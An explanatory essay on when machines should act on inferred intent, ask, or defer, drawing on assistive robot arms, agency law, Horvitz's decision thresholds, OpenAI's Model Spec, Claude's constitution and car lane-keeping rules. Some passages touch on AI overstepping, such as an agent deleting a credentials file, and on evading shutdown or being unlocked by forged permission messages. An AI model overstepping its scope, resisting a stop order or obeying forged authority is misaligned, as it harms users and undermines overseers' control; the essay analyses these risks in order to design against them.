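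A robot that estimates the person's goal from the arm's path also counts its own contribution as evidence. In the phone example, one second of blended movement adds only 0.2 cm to the excess for the blue cup, even though the person has pushed to the right the whole time. If the person had been in full control, the excess would have grown by 8.8 cm, making it much clearer that the blue cup was the wrong goal. The robot could avoid this problem by using only the joystick commands for its estimate.

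Another solution is to treat disagreement as a reason to yield. *BlenDAgger* (2026) describes a rule that gives people more control when their command differs from the robot's, when they push harder, or when the robot is uncertain. In the phone example, the two commands point 76 degrees apart, so this rule would tend to give control back to the person. However, the robot may also yield when the person's hand slips, which is when its help would be most useful.

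Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that if the robot shows what it is predicting and how confident it is, users can learn to move in ways that make their goals clearer. For instance, someone might swing the arm wide to the right to rule out the cup on the left. This should make the predictions more accurate, but the swing is closer to an explicit signal, like opening a car door to turn on the light. Relying on such movements also weakens the case for inference, because the user has to learn a convention and put effort into following it.

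### When the machine is overconfident

A robot is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. A poorly calibrated robot takes too much or too little control. In the first cup example, the robot was 86% confident because each 10 cm of detour counted as one unit of cost. The same movement would have made it 98% confident if each 5 cm had counted as a unit, but only 71% confident if each 20 cm had. The right scale depends on how accurately the person steers, so designers need to set it from records of real users, preferably of the person who will use the robot.

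Vision-language models need a different check. Casper runs its model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. Liu and colleagues found that Casper made more false predictions without this step. But agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because the model may make the same mistake in every run. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their model still lacks calibrated confidence estimates, so it is hard to know when to trust it.

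Both systems therefore infer what help to offer, then ask the user for an explicit signal before the robot takes over. The user still saves effort, since a single key press can replace a long stretch of steering. Asking for confirmation is a weaker policy than acting on inference alone, but the user still doesn't have to spell out the task.

### What a human agent may assume

People who act for others also have to infer what those others want, and the law limits when they may act on those inferences. In US law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another person, the principal, under the principal's control. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, excerpted in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agents have actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the principal wants. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* explains that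 this belief must rest on something the principal has said or done.

Section 2.02 extends this authority to acts that are "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands them. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) gives the example of an agent who has to drive a package across the country. The agent may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, even if nobody mentioned it. In another example, Paul hires Adam to buy rare books. Adam may sign a purchase contract, but not one that gives up Paul's right to a trial over unrelated childhood bullying. In a 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in a hospital admission form.

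These rules suit the coding agent told to clean up a folder. A reasonable assistant would understand the instruction to include the trash, but not the credentials file. The law lets an agent use inference to fill in an instruction, but not to override one. An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions. Its authority ends when it learns that the principal has withdrawn it, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree.

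How much of this applies to software is debatable. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons, in which the agent consents to act and owes the principal a duty of loyalty. A program is not a legal person and cannot take on such duties, and the Restatement's official commentary treats it as an instrument of whoever uses it. On that view, an AI agent that deletes the wrong file is a malfunctioning tool, and it has not exceeded its authority because it never had any.

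One reply is that designers can use the test without the legal relationship. Under Section 2.02, the test is what a reasonable person in the agent's position would understand, and we can apply it to a deletion without deciding whether the software consented to anything. In automated review, a second model could apply this test before an action goes ahead.

But human agents also have incentives to respect the limits of their authority. A lawyer who exceeds it may owe compensation or lose their licence, so they have good reason to ask when unsure. An AI agent has no money or licence to lose. A lawyer's misreading also tends to affect one client at a time, whereas a widely used model may misread the same instruction in the same way for thousands of people.

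## The case for setting the requirement by the stakes

A lawyer who is unsure what a client wants will usually check more carefully before selling the client's house than before ordering stationery. The third policy applies the same principle to machines. A machine needs little evidence of what the user wants to do something cautious or easy to undo, such as pausing or making a backup, but much more to do something harmful or hard to undo, such as deleting files or sending money. If the evidence is too weak to act on but too strong to ignore, the machine asks the user.

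The policy relies on inference for most decisions, as shared control does, and requires an explicit signal for a few, as vehicle regulators do. It works well only if questions take the user little time and effort and the machine can detect when its inferences are uncertain.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The usual model of this choice comes from LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program that Horvitz described in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to open the calendar or schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

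Horvitz assigns a value to each choice, both for when the user wants the action and for when they don't. The system then picks the choice with the highest expected value. Here is an example with invented values:

| Choice | User wants the action | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | +10 | −30 |
| Ask | +7 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the user wants the action, asking is worth a little less than acting because the question interrupts them and delays the result. If the user doesn't want it, asking is much better, because they can say no. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. The expected values are:

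acting: 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30

asking: 7p − 2(1 − p) = 9p − 2

doing nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above 2/9, or about 0.22. Acting is better than asking when 40p − 30 is more than 9p − 2, so when p is above 28/31, or about 0.90. Between those two thresholds, the machine should ask. If it could not ask, it would use a single threshold of 0.75 and make more mistakes on both sides of it.

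Suppose the harm from an unwanted action is 300 instead of 30. The machine should still ask once p is above 0.22, because asking does not risk that harm. But it should act without asking only if p is above 298/301, or just over 0.99. Raising the stakes therefore mostly means that the machine asks in cases where it would otherwise have acted without asking.

Circumstances change the thresholds too. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, and that a missed one is worse when the user is in a hurry. Questions can also bother a busy user more. Suppose asking is worth only +4 when the user wants the action and −15 when they don't. At the original stakes, asking is then never the best choice, and the machine should go back to the single threshold of 0.75. If the harm is 300, the same question is worth asking whenever p is between about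 0.79 and 0.98.

These calculations assume that people answer correctly. Suppose that one in ten people who don't want the action say yes anyway, perhaps out of habit. With a harm of 300, asking is worth −2 − (0.1 × 300) = −32 when the action is unwanted. The machine should therefore not ask unless p is above 0.82. Careless answers do the most damage when the stakes are high, which is also when this policy relies most on asking.

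A machine with shifting thresholds is also harder to predict than one that always waits for the user to press a button. LookOut reduced this problem by letting users set the two thresholds themselves. If a user ignored an offer, LookOut withdrew it after a while, so silence counted as a no.

### Making the action easier to undo

Horvitz recommends that an uncertain system do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and let the user choose.

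An agent cleaning up a folder could similarly archive files instead of deleting them. Suppose that archiving is worth +9 if the user wanted the files gone, since they still take up space, and −3 if the user wanted to keep them where they were. With the other values as in the table, the agent should ask only if p is between 0.22 and 0.33. It should archive the files between 0.33 and about 0.96, and delete them only above that. When the agent can take an action that is easy to undo, it no longer needs to ask most of the questions.

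Some actions have no such version. Nobody can reliably take back an email once the recipient has read it. An agent may also misjudge how much harm a mistake would do, for example because it doesn't know that a file is the only copy. The agent should therefore treat an action as hard to undo unless it has good evidence otherwise.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its GPT models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version on 29 October 2026, OpenAI says that models should use judgment in situations their instructions do not cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

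A model may infer what its user wants, within limits. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model undermines human agency when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, if a user might regret sending an angry email, the model can raise that possibility, but it may not treat its prediction as a decision the user has already made. Quietly failing to send the email would break this rule even if the prediction were correct.

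OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* already had detailed rules on autonomy, and Mowshowitz sees little change of philosophy or practice in the 2026 update. Under the 2025 rules, the model and the user share an understanding of the task's scope, which covers the sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. For example, if a user asks the model to book a business trip to London, it reads back the dates, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000, and then books everything after one approval.

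The model may not go outside the scope without approval, even if that seems to be in the user's best interest. To deal with outdated signals, every scope has a time limit, after which the model must stop until the user confirms a new scope. OpenAI also warned against making scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of approving everything.

The 2025 rules were stricter about actions with side effects, especially irreversible ones. A model that suspects a mistake in its instructions should lean towards asking before it does anything that could cause harm. If a user asks it to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails, it should offer to list the newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. Like "clean up this folder", the command is explicit but doesn't specify which items it covers.

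In the 2026 version, OpenAI moved the main rule on side effects from the "root" level, which users cannot override, to the "user" level, which they can. Mowshowitz regrets the change. But users must still override a user-level rule explicitly, whereas context alone can override a weaker "guideline". A user can therefore tell the model to disregard side effects, but the model should not infer this because the user seems to be in a hurry.

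The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from adopting the goal of evading shutdown and required any sub-agents they used to respect orders to stop work. The current version adds a section on human oversight. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), models should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not circumvent monitoring, correction or shutdown. The Spec describes only intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow it.

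### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, relies more on judgment and less on procedure. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed. If Claude notices other bugs while fixing the one it was asked about, it should point them out but need not fix them.

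Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but Askell and Carlsmith also consider it a failing if Claude asks more questions than necessary during simple tasks. They think unhelpfulness has real downsides, so doing nothing is not automatically safe. When an action could cause severe or irreversible harm, however, they don't want Claude to take it, even if someone clearly asks for it.

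The constitution calls for more caution about requests that unlock behaviour than about requests to be more careful. Suppose the business running an app has allowed Claude to swear, but a message in the user's part of the conversation claims to come from that business and tells Claude not to. Claude can stop swearing without checking who wrote the message. If the message instead claimed to permit something Claude would not do for an ordinary user, Claude should be wary of giving it more than a user's authority.

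This point is narrower than the general argument from stakes. Askell and Carlsmith argue that Claude would stop swearing for any user who asked, so it doesn't matter who sent the message. Their rule also helps against forgery, since an attacker usually gains more from a forged permission than from a forged request to be careful. But such a request can help an attacker, such as a burglar who wants a security system to be more cautious about raising the alarm.

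Askell and Carlsmith apply similar reasoning to requests to stop. If Anthropic asks Claude to pause, Claude should comply and express any disagreement openly. They call stopping a "null action" that is rarely harmful, and consider the ability to stop Claude an important safety mechanism. Claude should still be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, but a request to pause needs less scrutiny than a request to unlock restricted behavior.

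Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI addressed this by telling models to prepare for interruptions, for instance by backing up data before an irreversible step and recording what they had done. This preparation reduces the harm from a mistaken stop, so stopping on weak evidence is easier to justify. It leaves open whether a machine should obey an order to stop when it is confident that the order is a mistake, a question theorists study using a model called the off-switch game.

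### When the action itself grants permission

Another way to make a strict requirement practical is to get the signal from something the user was going to do anyway. Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed this for phones and computers in *User-Driven Access Control* (2012). At the time, apps typically got access either through a list of permissions that users accepted at installation or through prompts that interrupted them later. Both approaches separate the permission from the reason for it. Users who accept the list may not know when the app will use the camera, and users who see a prompt may just want to dismiss it.

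Roesner and colleagues instead have the operating system provide a camera button that an app can place on its own screen. When the user presses the button to take a picture, the system treats the press as permission and gives the app access to the camera without asking a separate question. The permission can also be as narrow as the action, so that one press allows one picture and doesn't let the app turn the camera on again later.

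The press is good evidence only if the user knows what they are pressing. The operating system therefore has to stop the app from faking a press, covering the button, or changing its appearance. If an app could hide the camera button under a picture of a "next" button, users would grant access without meaning to.

In the earlier example's terms, this design makes asking almost as good as acting when the user wants the action, and almost no trouble when they don't. An indicator stalk that starts a lane change and the enabling switch on an industrial robot work in much the same way. Many systems also give an app access to a file when the user selects it in a file-picking window, but not to the rest of the folder.

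The method is harder to apply to AI agents, because people use them to avoid pressing the buttons themselves. If an agent operates the phone and presses the camera button, the press shows only what the agent decided. Users still take some actions that could grant narrow permissions. Someone who attaches a document to a request presumably wants the agent to read it, and someone who types a colleague's address and asks the agent to send the document there has approved that recipient. Neither action permits the agent to search the user's other files.

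### Can the machine tell when it is unsure?

The three-way choice is only as good as the estimate of p. Suppose that a machine estimates p at 0.95 in cases where users want the action only 80% of the time. With the original values, it will act, which is worth 2 on average, although asking is worth 5.2. If the possible harm is 300, even a small error in p can be serious. A machine that estimates p at 0.995 will act, but if the true figure is 0.95, acting is worth −5.5 and asking is worth about 6.6.

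Checking whether a machine is that reliable also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, designers need about 300 representative cases in a row without a mistake. They are unlikely to have that many examples of the rare and dangerous actions for which they need the most accurate estimates.

Ren, Dixit and colleagues addressed part of the problem in *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) using conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps a list of plausible answers long enough to include the right one with a chosen frequency. In one example, a person asks a robot to put a bowl in the microwave, but the counter has two, one metal and one plastic. A language model lists the possible next actions and gives each a score.

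To decide which scores are high enough, the designers first collect situations in which they know the right action. Suppose they have 99 of these and want the list to include the right action at least 90% of the time. They sort the scores that the model gave to the right actions, from highest to lowest, and take the 90th as the cut-off. (The rule is to multiply the number of situations plus one by the target frequency, and round up.)

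Suppose the cut-off is 0.15. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both stay on the list and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.90 and the metal bowl 0.06, only the plastic bowl remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

The scores do not have to be accurate probabilities. If the model often gives the right action a low score, the cut-off will be low, more options will stay on the list, and the robot will ask more often. A poor model therefore takes more of the user's time, but the list still includes the right action as often as the designers intended. Ren and colleagues also add an option for actions that are not on the list. The robot arm that reached for the wrong cup had no such option.

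The guarantee applies only to situations like those in the sample, so a robot calibrated in one kitchen may be unreliable in another. It is also an average, so a robot that is right 90% of the time overall could be right almost always about bowls and much less often about medicines. Designers can calibrate separately for dangerous actions and choose a stricter target, but they then need more examples of those actions, at least 99 for a target of 99% and at least 999 for 99.9%.

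Later work has focused on reducing unnecessary questions. In *Introspective Planning* (2024), Liang, Zhang and Fisac have the language model look up explanations of similar past cases and reason about what is ambiguous before it scores the options. They found that combining this with conformal prediction let the robot ask fewer unnecessary questions while keeping its statistical guarantee. The method still needs representative examples.

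Coding agents have a harder task than choosing between two bowls, because an instruction may be ambiguous in ways nobody has listed. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on 750 programming problems, each rewritten in three ways. One version left out the goal, another left out technical requirements, and the third replaced a precise term with a vague one. The researchers told all the agents to ask for clarification, and a scripted user answered their follow-up questions.

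The agents' first replies covered 77% to 87% of the main points that needed clarifying, but only 54% to 66% of the missing technical details. Their results varied much more in longer conversations, where GPT5-Coder obtained 95% of the missing details and CodeLlama-70B only 39%. The software around the model seems to matter as well, since GPT-5 obtained 75% of the details in Codex and 40% in Aider, another coding tool.

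Li and colleagues found that vague terms caused agents the most trouble. The agents could readily detect missing information but struggled to recognise when a term in the instruction, such as "clean up", was too vague. An agent that doesn't notice the vagueness will be confident in its reading, so it won't ask even if its threshold for acting is very high.

In a separate test, GPT-4o, an older model, solved 89% of the problems after receiving the missing information but only 9% when it had to guess. The drop is so large partly because human reviewers had checked that the ambiguous versions could not be solved without assumptions. The result is weak evidence of how often guessing fails in ordinary work.

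*ClarEval* is better evidence of whether agents ask good questions than of whether they know when to ask. Every instruction in the test was ambiguous, so an agent could not lose marks for questioning a clear one. The agents all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. A fuller test would mix clear and ambiguous instructions, leave out the advice to ask, and count both needless questions and harmful guesses.

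Until designers have such evidence, they can require an explicit yes for actions such as payments and permanent deletions, however confident the machine is. Askell and Carlsmith, who generally prefer judgment to rules, accept that clear rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm. The machine then only has to detect that it is about to delete something, which is usually easier than detecting that it has misunderstood the request. The drawback is that it will also ask before deleting files that are obviously unwanted.

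## Can a car tell a deliberate manoeuvre from a mistake?

Emergency lane keeping has about a second to judge what a driver wants, which is too little time to ask. New cars and vans in the EU must have it. A camera finds the lane markings, and software estimates how far the tyres are from the line and how fast the car is moving sideways towards it. If the car is about to leave its lane, the system checks for signs that the driver means to, such as an indicator or a turn of the wheel. If it finds none, it steers the car back or brakes individual wheels to turn it. It can err by letting a drowsy driver drift off the road or by steering against one who is pulling out around a cyclist.

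Under the European Commission's 2021 regulation, the system must correct drifts across solid lines at speeds from 70 to 130 km/h before a tyre is more than 30 cm over the line. A tyre moving sideways at 0.5 metres per second, the highest drift speed the rules cover, travels those 30 cm in 0.6 seconds. At the lowest, 0.2 metres per second, it takes 1.5 seconds. The car can start to act before it reaches the line, but it doesn't have time to put a question on the dashboard and wait for an answer.

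### The exception for dashed lines

The rules are more lenient at dashed lines, which drivers may legally cross. The Commission considered it "particularly difficult" for current technology to assess whether a driver crossing one means to do so. It also worried that needless corrections would lead drivers to switch the system off. At a dashed line, therefore, the system only has to warn the driver, and the manufacturer may suppress even the warning if the driver does something that indicates they intend to leave the lane. This follows the policy of matching the requirement to the stakes, since a needless warning does less harm than a needless steering correction.

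The regulation lets the manufacturer choose how the car detects intent. The manufacturer must give the approval authority's testers a list of what the car measures, a basic description of how it decides to hold back, and limit values where possible. The testers use these documents to check that the car would not treat an accidental drift as a deliberate manoeuvre.

The track test of lane keeping covers only one of the two errors, failing to correct an unintended drift. A tester drives at 72 km/h, sets the car drifting towards a solid line and applies no force to the wheel. The car passes if it stays within the 30 cm limit. No comparable test counts how often the car opposes drivers who mean to cross. Under the rules, the design should minimise such interventions, and the force needed to overcome one is limited to 50 newtons. A manufacturer that wants to be sure of passing therefore has a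 reason to make the system intervene somewhat too readily.

Drivers can switch the system off, but only with at least two deliberate actions, so an accidental touch is not enough. They might press and hold a button, or select a menu option and confirm it. The system comes back on each time the driver starts the car, so switching it off on a narrow country lane does not leave it off for a motorway trip the next week. The rules make it easier to silence the audible warnings for a driver who is only tired of the beeping, and doing so must not disable the steering correction.

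### Why an accurate detector still opposes many drivers

Most line crossings without a signal are deliberate. In the Gothenburg study, the indicator was off at the start of about 40% of lane changes. An American study of 12,000 vehicles, published by the engineering society SAE in 2012, found that drivers failed to use their indicators properly in about half of lane changes. Suppose someone changes lanes 20 times a day and starts eight of those changes without a signal. Even if they also drift over a line every other day, which would be a lot, about 94% of their unsignalled crossings are deliberate.

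In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 unsignalled crossings are deliberate and 50 are drifts, and a detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. On average, it correctly identifies 47.5 of the 50 drifts. It also mistakes 5% of the 950 deliberate crossings for drifts, which is another 47.5. Half of the car's corrections therefore oppose drivers who meant to cross.

The result depends on how common drifts are. If 500 of the 1,000 crossings were drifts, the same detector would correct 475 of them and oppose only 25 deliberate drivers, so 95% of its corrections would be right. Drivers have fewer legitimate reasons to cross a solid line than a dashed one, so drifts probably make up a larger share of solid-line crossings. This is a good reason for the Commission to require corrections at solid lines and only warnings at dashed ones, even if the detector is equally accurate at both.

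A manufacturer can also make the detector more tolerant, so that it recognises, say, 99% of deliberate crossings but only 80% of drifts. With 950 deliberate crossings and 50 drifts, the car now opposes 9.5 deliberate crossings instead of 47.5, but corrects 40 drifts instead of 47.5. The two settings differ on 45.5 crossings, of which 38, or 84%, are deliberate. The tolerant setting is therefore slightly better by the standard in the earlier lane-keeping example, where the car should defer whenever the probability that the driver meant to cross is above 80%.

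### Drivers who switch it off

Some drivers turn off systems that annoy them, which strengthens the case for tolerance. In a study published in 2018, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund, examined nearly 1,000 cars brought to dealers for servicing. Front-crash prevention systems were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure warning systems were on in only 51%.

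Annoyance seems to be a large part of why drivers switch these systems off. In a 2019 survey by the market-research company J.D. Power, 23% of American owners with lane-keeping or lane-centring systems found the alerts annoying. Of those owners, 61% sometimes switched the system off, compared with 21% of the others. The survey doesn't show how many alerts were wrong, and a driver may find a correct warning annoying too. Both studies also predate the EU rules that require the system to come back on at every start, so switch-off rates in new European cars could be quite different.

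Suppose that half of drivers switch off the strict detector and a tenth switch off the tolerant one. The strict detector corrects 95% of drifts when it is on, but only 47.5% of all drifts, because half the cars have it off. The tolerant detector corrects 80% when it is on and 72% overall, so it prevents more accidents despite being less sensitive.

Switching the system off is an explicit signal, but it is much broader than most of these drivers need. Someone who wants the car to stop resisting when they steer around parked vans also has to turn off the system that protects them if they fall asleep. Requiring two button presses makes it harder to switch the system off by accident, but doesn't reduce the tugs that make drivers want to switch it off.

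### What Euro NCAP rewards

Euro NCAP, the European programme that publishes safety ratings for new cars, has tried to get manufacturers to reduce those tugs. Its ratings are voluntary, but a poor one is bad publicity. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) calls the protocols that apply from 2026 the programme's most significant overhaul in over a decade. The July 2026 version of Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* awards 20 points for lane keeping and related functions, including five for what it calls driver acceptance.

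Two of those five points depend on how the car behaves when it intervenes. A robot holds the steering wheel still at 70 km/h while the car tries to steer away from a solid line. The car must apply no more than 3.0 newton-metres of torque, plus an allowance of 0.5. On a steering wheel 38 cm across, 3.5 newton-metres is about 18 newtons of force at the rim, just over a third of the legal limit of 50 newtons. The car must also either turn the wheel gently or return to a suitable position in the lane instead of swinging across it.

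Earlier versions limited both how hard and how long the car could resist. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions Protocol* (2025), issued in March, did not allow the car to work against the driver's intent for more than about one second. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* (2025), the October version, kept the limit as one of four conditions, of which a car had to meet at least three. The July 2026 version does not include the limit.

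With a time limit, persistence counts as evidence of intent. Someone who holds the wheel against the car for a full second usually means to, but a driver who has fallen asleep with an arm across the wheel can apply the same force for just as long, and then it is almost no evidence of intent. In the October version, Euro NCAP accordingly let manufacturers make the car harder to override if it detected that the driver was asleep.

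The remaining three points go to cars that take the driver's state into account. Both 2025 versions suggested ways to do this using gaze. For example, if the driver is looking out of the left-hand window while the car drifts to the right, the drift is probably an accident and the car can become more sensitive to it. Steady steering could count as evidence that the driver was in control. In the October version, the car could treat an indicator as proof of intent even when it had classified the driver as distracted or impaired.

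The 2026 conditions are stricter. The car must reduce its resistance, or not intervene at all, only if the driver is attentive, unimpaired and watching the road, and is also doing something that implies they intend to leave the lane. If the driver becomes distracted or drowsy, the car must restore full support immediately. If it can no longer tell what state the driver is in, it must do so in less than a second.

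Requiring evidence from both gaze and steering makes sense because each covers a weakness of the other. A daydreaming driver may keep their eyes on the road but is unlikely to steer purposefully out of the lane. A driver reaching for a phone may jog the wheel in a way that looks like steering, but their eyes will usually be elsewhere. A driver who stares ahead half asleep and makes a clumsy correction could still pass both tests.

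However attentive the driver is, the car must keep its full support near the edge of the road, or when another vehicle is oncoming or overtaking. The earlier arithmetic supports this. Suppose a vehicle in the next lane makes an uncorrected drift ten times as harmful, raising its penalty to 800, while the penalty for a needless tug stays at 20. The car should then defer only if the probability that the driver means to cross is above 800/820, or about 98%. Only 84% of the 45.5 crossings on which the two settings disagreed were deliberate, so the car should now resist on all of them.

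Manufacturers describe their methods to Euro NCAP, whose laboratories may test the car with both attentive and inattentive drivers. Like the EU rules, Euro NCAP sets no limit on how often a car may oppose drivers who mean to cross a lane marking, and a car can earn all five points without anyone having counted its mistakes on ordinary roads.

### An indicator does not clear the lane

Some Euro NCAP tests assume that the driver intends to change lanes. The test car travels at 50 to 90 km/h while another car or a motorcycle, going 10 km/h faster, comes up beside it. The test car's indicator comes on about a second before the car starts to move over. The two vehicles would collide if nothing intervened. To pass, the test car must avoid any contact and, if the other vehicle is a motorcycle, stay more than 30 cm away from it.

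Separate tests simulate an accidental drift towards an overtaking vehicle, with a sideways speed of 0.3 to 0.6 metres per second in the standard range. The range for the deliberate lane change is 0.5 to 0.7. These ranges overlap, so a car can't reliably tell a drift from a lane change by sideways speed alone. It doesn't need to in these tests, because it has to prevent the collision in both cases.

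A lit indicator is strong evidence that the driver wants to change lanes, but little evidence that the lane is free. The driver may not have seen a motorcycle there. Nearly everyone who indicates in that situation wants to change lanes safely and would stay put if they knew about the motorcycle. A car that resists the lane change is therefore probably doing what the driver wants, even though it opposes what they are trying to do at that moment.

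This reasoning could justify almost any interference if the car's assessment always took priority over the driver's. Lane keeping limits this danger by letting the car act only on a specific fact that it can detect and the driver may have missed, such as a vehicle alongside, rather than on a general assessment of the driver's plans. The driver must also be able to override any intervention.

A driver who is swerving to avoid a child, and would rather hit the car alongside, can therefore still pull harder. The first tug on the wheel warns the driver that something is there, since there is no time for a warning in words. The driver's response, either letting the wheel go back or overcoming the resistance, then indicates whether the swerve is deliberate. Overcoming 18 newtons takes little effort, but it does take some time, and a swerving driver may have very little.

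### Brake, accelerator and wheel

Overriding is more complicated when the car has been steering and controlling its speed for miles, because it has to work out how long the driver wants to take over. Under the original text of UNECE's Regulation 171, the answer depends on which control the driver uses.

If the driver brakes harder than the system is already braking, the system's speed control gives way and must not resume until the driver takes a separate action. If the driver accelerates more than the system would, the speed control also gives way, but it resumes automatically afterwards. Turning the wheel overrides the steering assistance, and the force needed is again no more than 50 newtons. The system may stay active as long as the driver's input has priority, and it may let the driver make small corrections, for example to avoid a pothole. The same overrides apply whether the driver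 commanded a manoeuvre, confirmed it or was only notified of it.

The rules demand an explicit signal only after braking, which fits what drivers usually mean by each pedal. A driver who brakes has often seen a hazard that the system missed, and a car that sped up again as soon as the driver released the pedal could drive into it. A driver who accelerates typically wants a brief burst of speed, perhaps to let another car merge behind, and can press the pedal again if the system slows down too soon. A wrong guess after braking could therefore be much more harmful than a wrong guess after accelerating.

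An override also shouldn't affect more than the driver intended. Pressing the accelerator is good evidence that the driver wants to go faster, but it gives no evidence that they are ready to steer. The system may not assist above the country's maximum speed limit, so a driver who accelerates past it could cause the steering assistance to stop as well. If their hands are off the wheel, nobody is then steering. The regulation requires manufacturers to plan for such cases, for example by ensuring that the steering assistance does not cut out while the driver's hands are off the wheel.

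### Overriding by accident

Drivers sometimes override a system without realising it. In April 2024, the US road-safety agency NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which combines cruise control with a steering function called Autosteer. The agency had reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because there was too little data or another vehicle was at fault. In 111 of the remaining 467, the car left the road after the driver's inputs had inadvertently disengaged Autosteer.

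In these cases, the car mistakenly deferred. It treated a movement of the wheel as an instruction to stop steering, when the driver had perhaps only shifted their grip. The driver then did not take over in time. Engineers call this mode confusion, meaning that the person is wrong about what the machine is doing. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023, it acknowledged in its report to NHTSA that the risk of a crash may increase if the driver fails to recognise that Autosteer is off.

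NHTSA also criticised how Autopilot responded to steering. It resisted when drivers tried to adjust the wheel, and Autosteer switched off if they overcame the resistance. The agency thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. Other manufacturers' systems paused their steering assistance while the driver steered and then resumed it automatically, as Regulation 171 allows.

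The 111 crashes do not show how often such disengagements are dangerous, because nobody counted the times when drivers noticed and carried on safely. Pausing also carries a risk, because a driver who has deliberately taken over to pass roadworks may be surprised when the car begins to steer again. But that driver has their hands on the wheel and can override the car a second time, whereas a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering may not be ready to act. When a light touch is ambiguous, it seems safer for the car to defer briefly, and clearly show that it is doing so, than to defer permanently.

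### The wrong pedal

In the cases so far, more force from the driver has generally been stronger evidence of intent. The opposite can be true when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake, because someone who thinks their foot is on the brake will often press harder when the car surges forward.

UN Regulation 175, which the United Nations lists as in force since 23 June 2025, covers systems that detect when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. The system senses objects in front of and behind the car and prevents sudden, unwanted acceleration towards them. According to *Pedal Misapplication Prevention*, from the online electric car guide EVKX, it may warn the driver, limit the power or apply the brakes. It uses the car's speed, its gear and how far the pedal is pressed, among other things.

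Japan proposed the rule because of its ageing population. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers there are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. In British crash data, seven out of eight such cases involved automatics, and the regulation applies only to automatic passenger vehicles. Manufacturers do not have to fit the system, but DriveSpark's *Euro NCAP Introduces Four-Stage Safety Protocols To Address Modern Driving Risks* notes that Euro NCAP now gives points for preventing pedal errors.

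When Japan raised the idea at a UN meeting in September 2022, Germany pointed out that such a system could override the driver, and France asked about false positives, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Both concerns are reasonable. The accelerator is a dedicated control with an agreed meaning, and Regulation 171 gives it priority over the car's own choice of speed, but here the car disregards it.

Intervening is justified because hardly anyone deliberately accelerates hard into a wall. Suppose that in ten million parking manoeuvres, drivers stamp on the accelerator with an obstacle a metre ahead 100 times by mistake and ten times on purpose, perhaps to climb a steep ramp that the sensors misidentify as a wall. A car that intervened every time would be right in 91% of cases. Lane keeping is harder because, although drifting out of a lane is a far more common mistake than pressing the wrong pedal,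 drivers also constantly cross lane lines on purpose without indicating.

The stakes also usually favour intervening, because a driver whose car hesitates at the foot of a ramp loses only a few seconds. But a driver trapped between the barriers of a level crossing may need to break through one before a train arrives, and a few seconds' delay could be fatal.

Such a driver needs a way to override the system, and one signal might be to lift the foot off the pedal completely and press again. A driver who knows where their foot is can do this in less than a second, but someone who thinks they are braking in an emergency is unlikely to let go of the pedal. Pressing harder can't be the signal, because people who have mistaken the pedal do that too.

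## What people do and prefer with assistive robots

Someone using an assistive robot usually has more time to signal than a driver in an emergency, but each signal may take a lot of effort. *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a man with access to a robot arm that had no automatic functions. He said that picking up one piece of fruit and bringing it to his mouth would take him about 45 minutes. A trial with the researchers' feeding robot, which performed most of the task itself, took a minute and a half on average.

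A robotic arm that infers what its user wants could save much of that effort, but the user may not like it better. In several experiments, people worked faster with one method and preferred another.

### The cost of switching modes

The Kinova JACO, a robot arm that mounts on a wheelchair, has a joystick with three modes: one moves the hand along three axes, one rotates it about three axes, and one opens and closes the gripper. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa (2016), in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*, interviewed three people who used the arm at home every day. These users found it hard to remember which mode they were in, and often relied on their caregivers for help with tasks such as eating because the arm needed so many movements.

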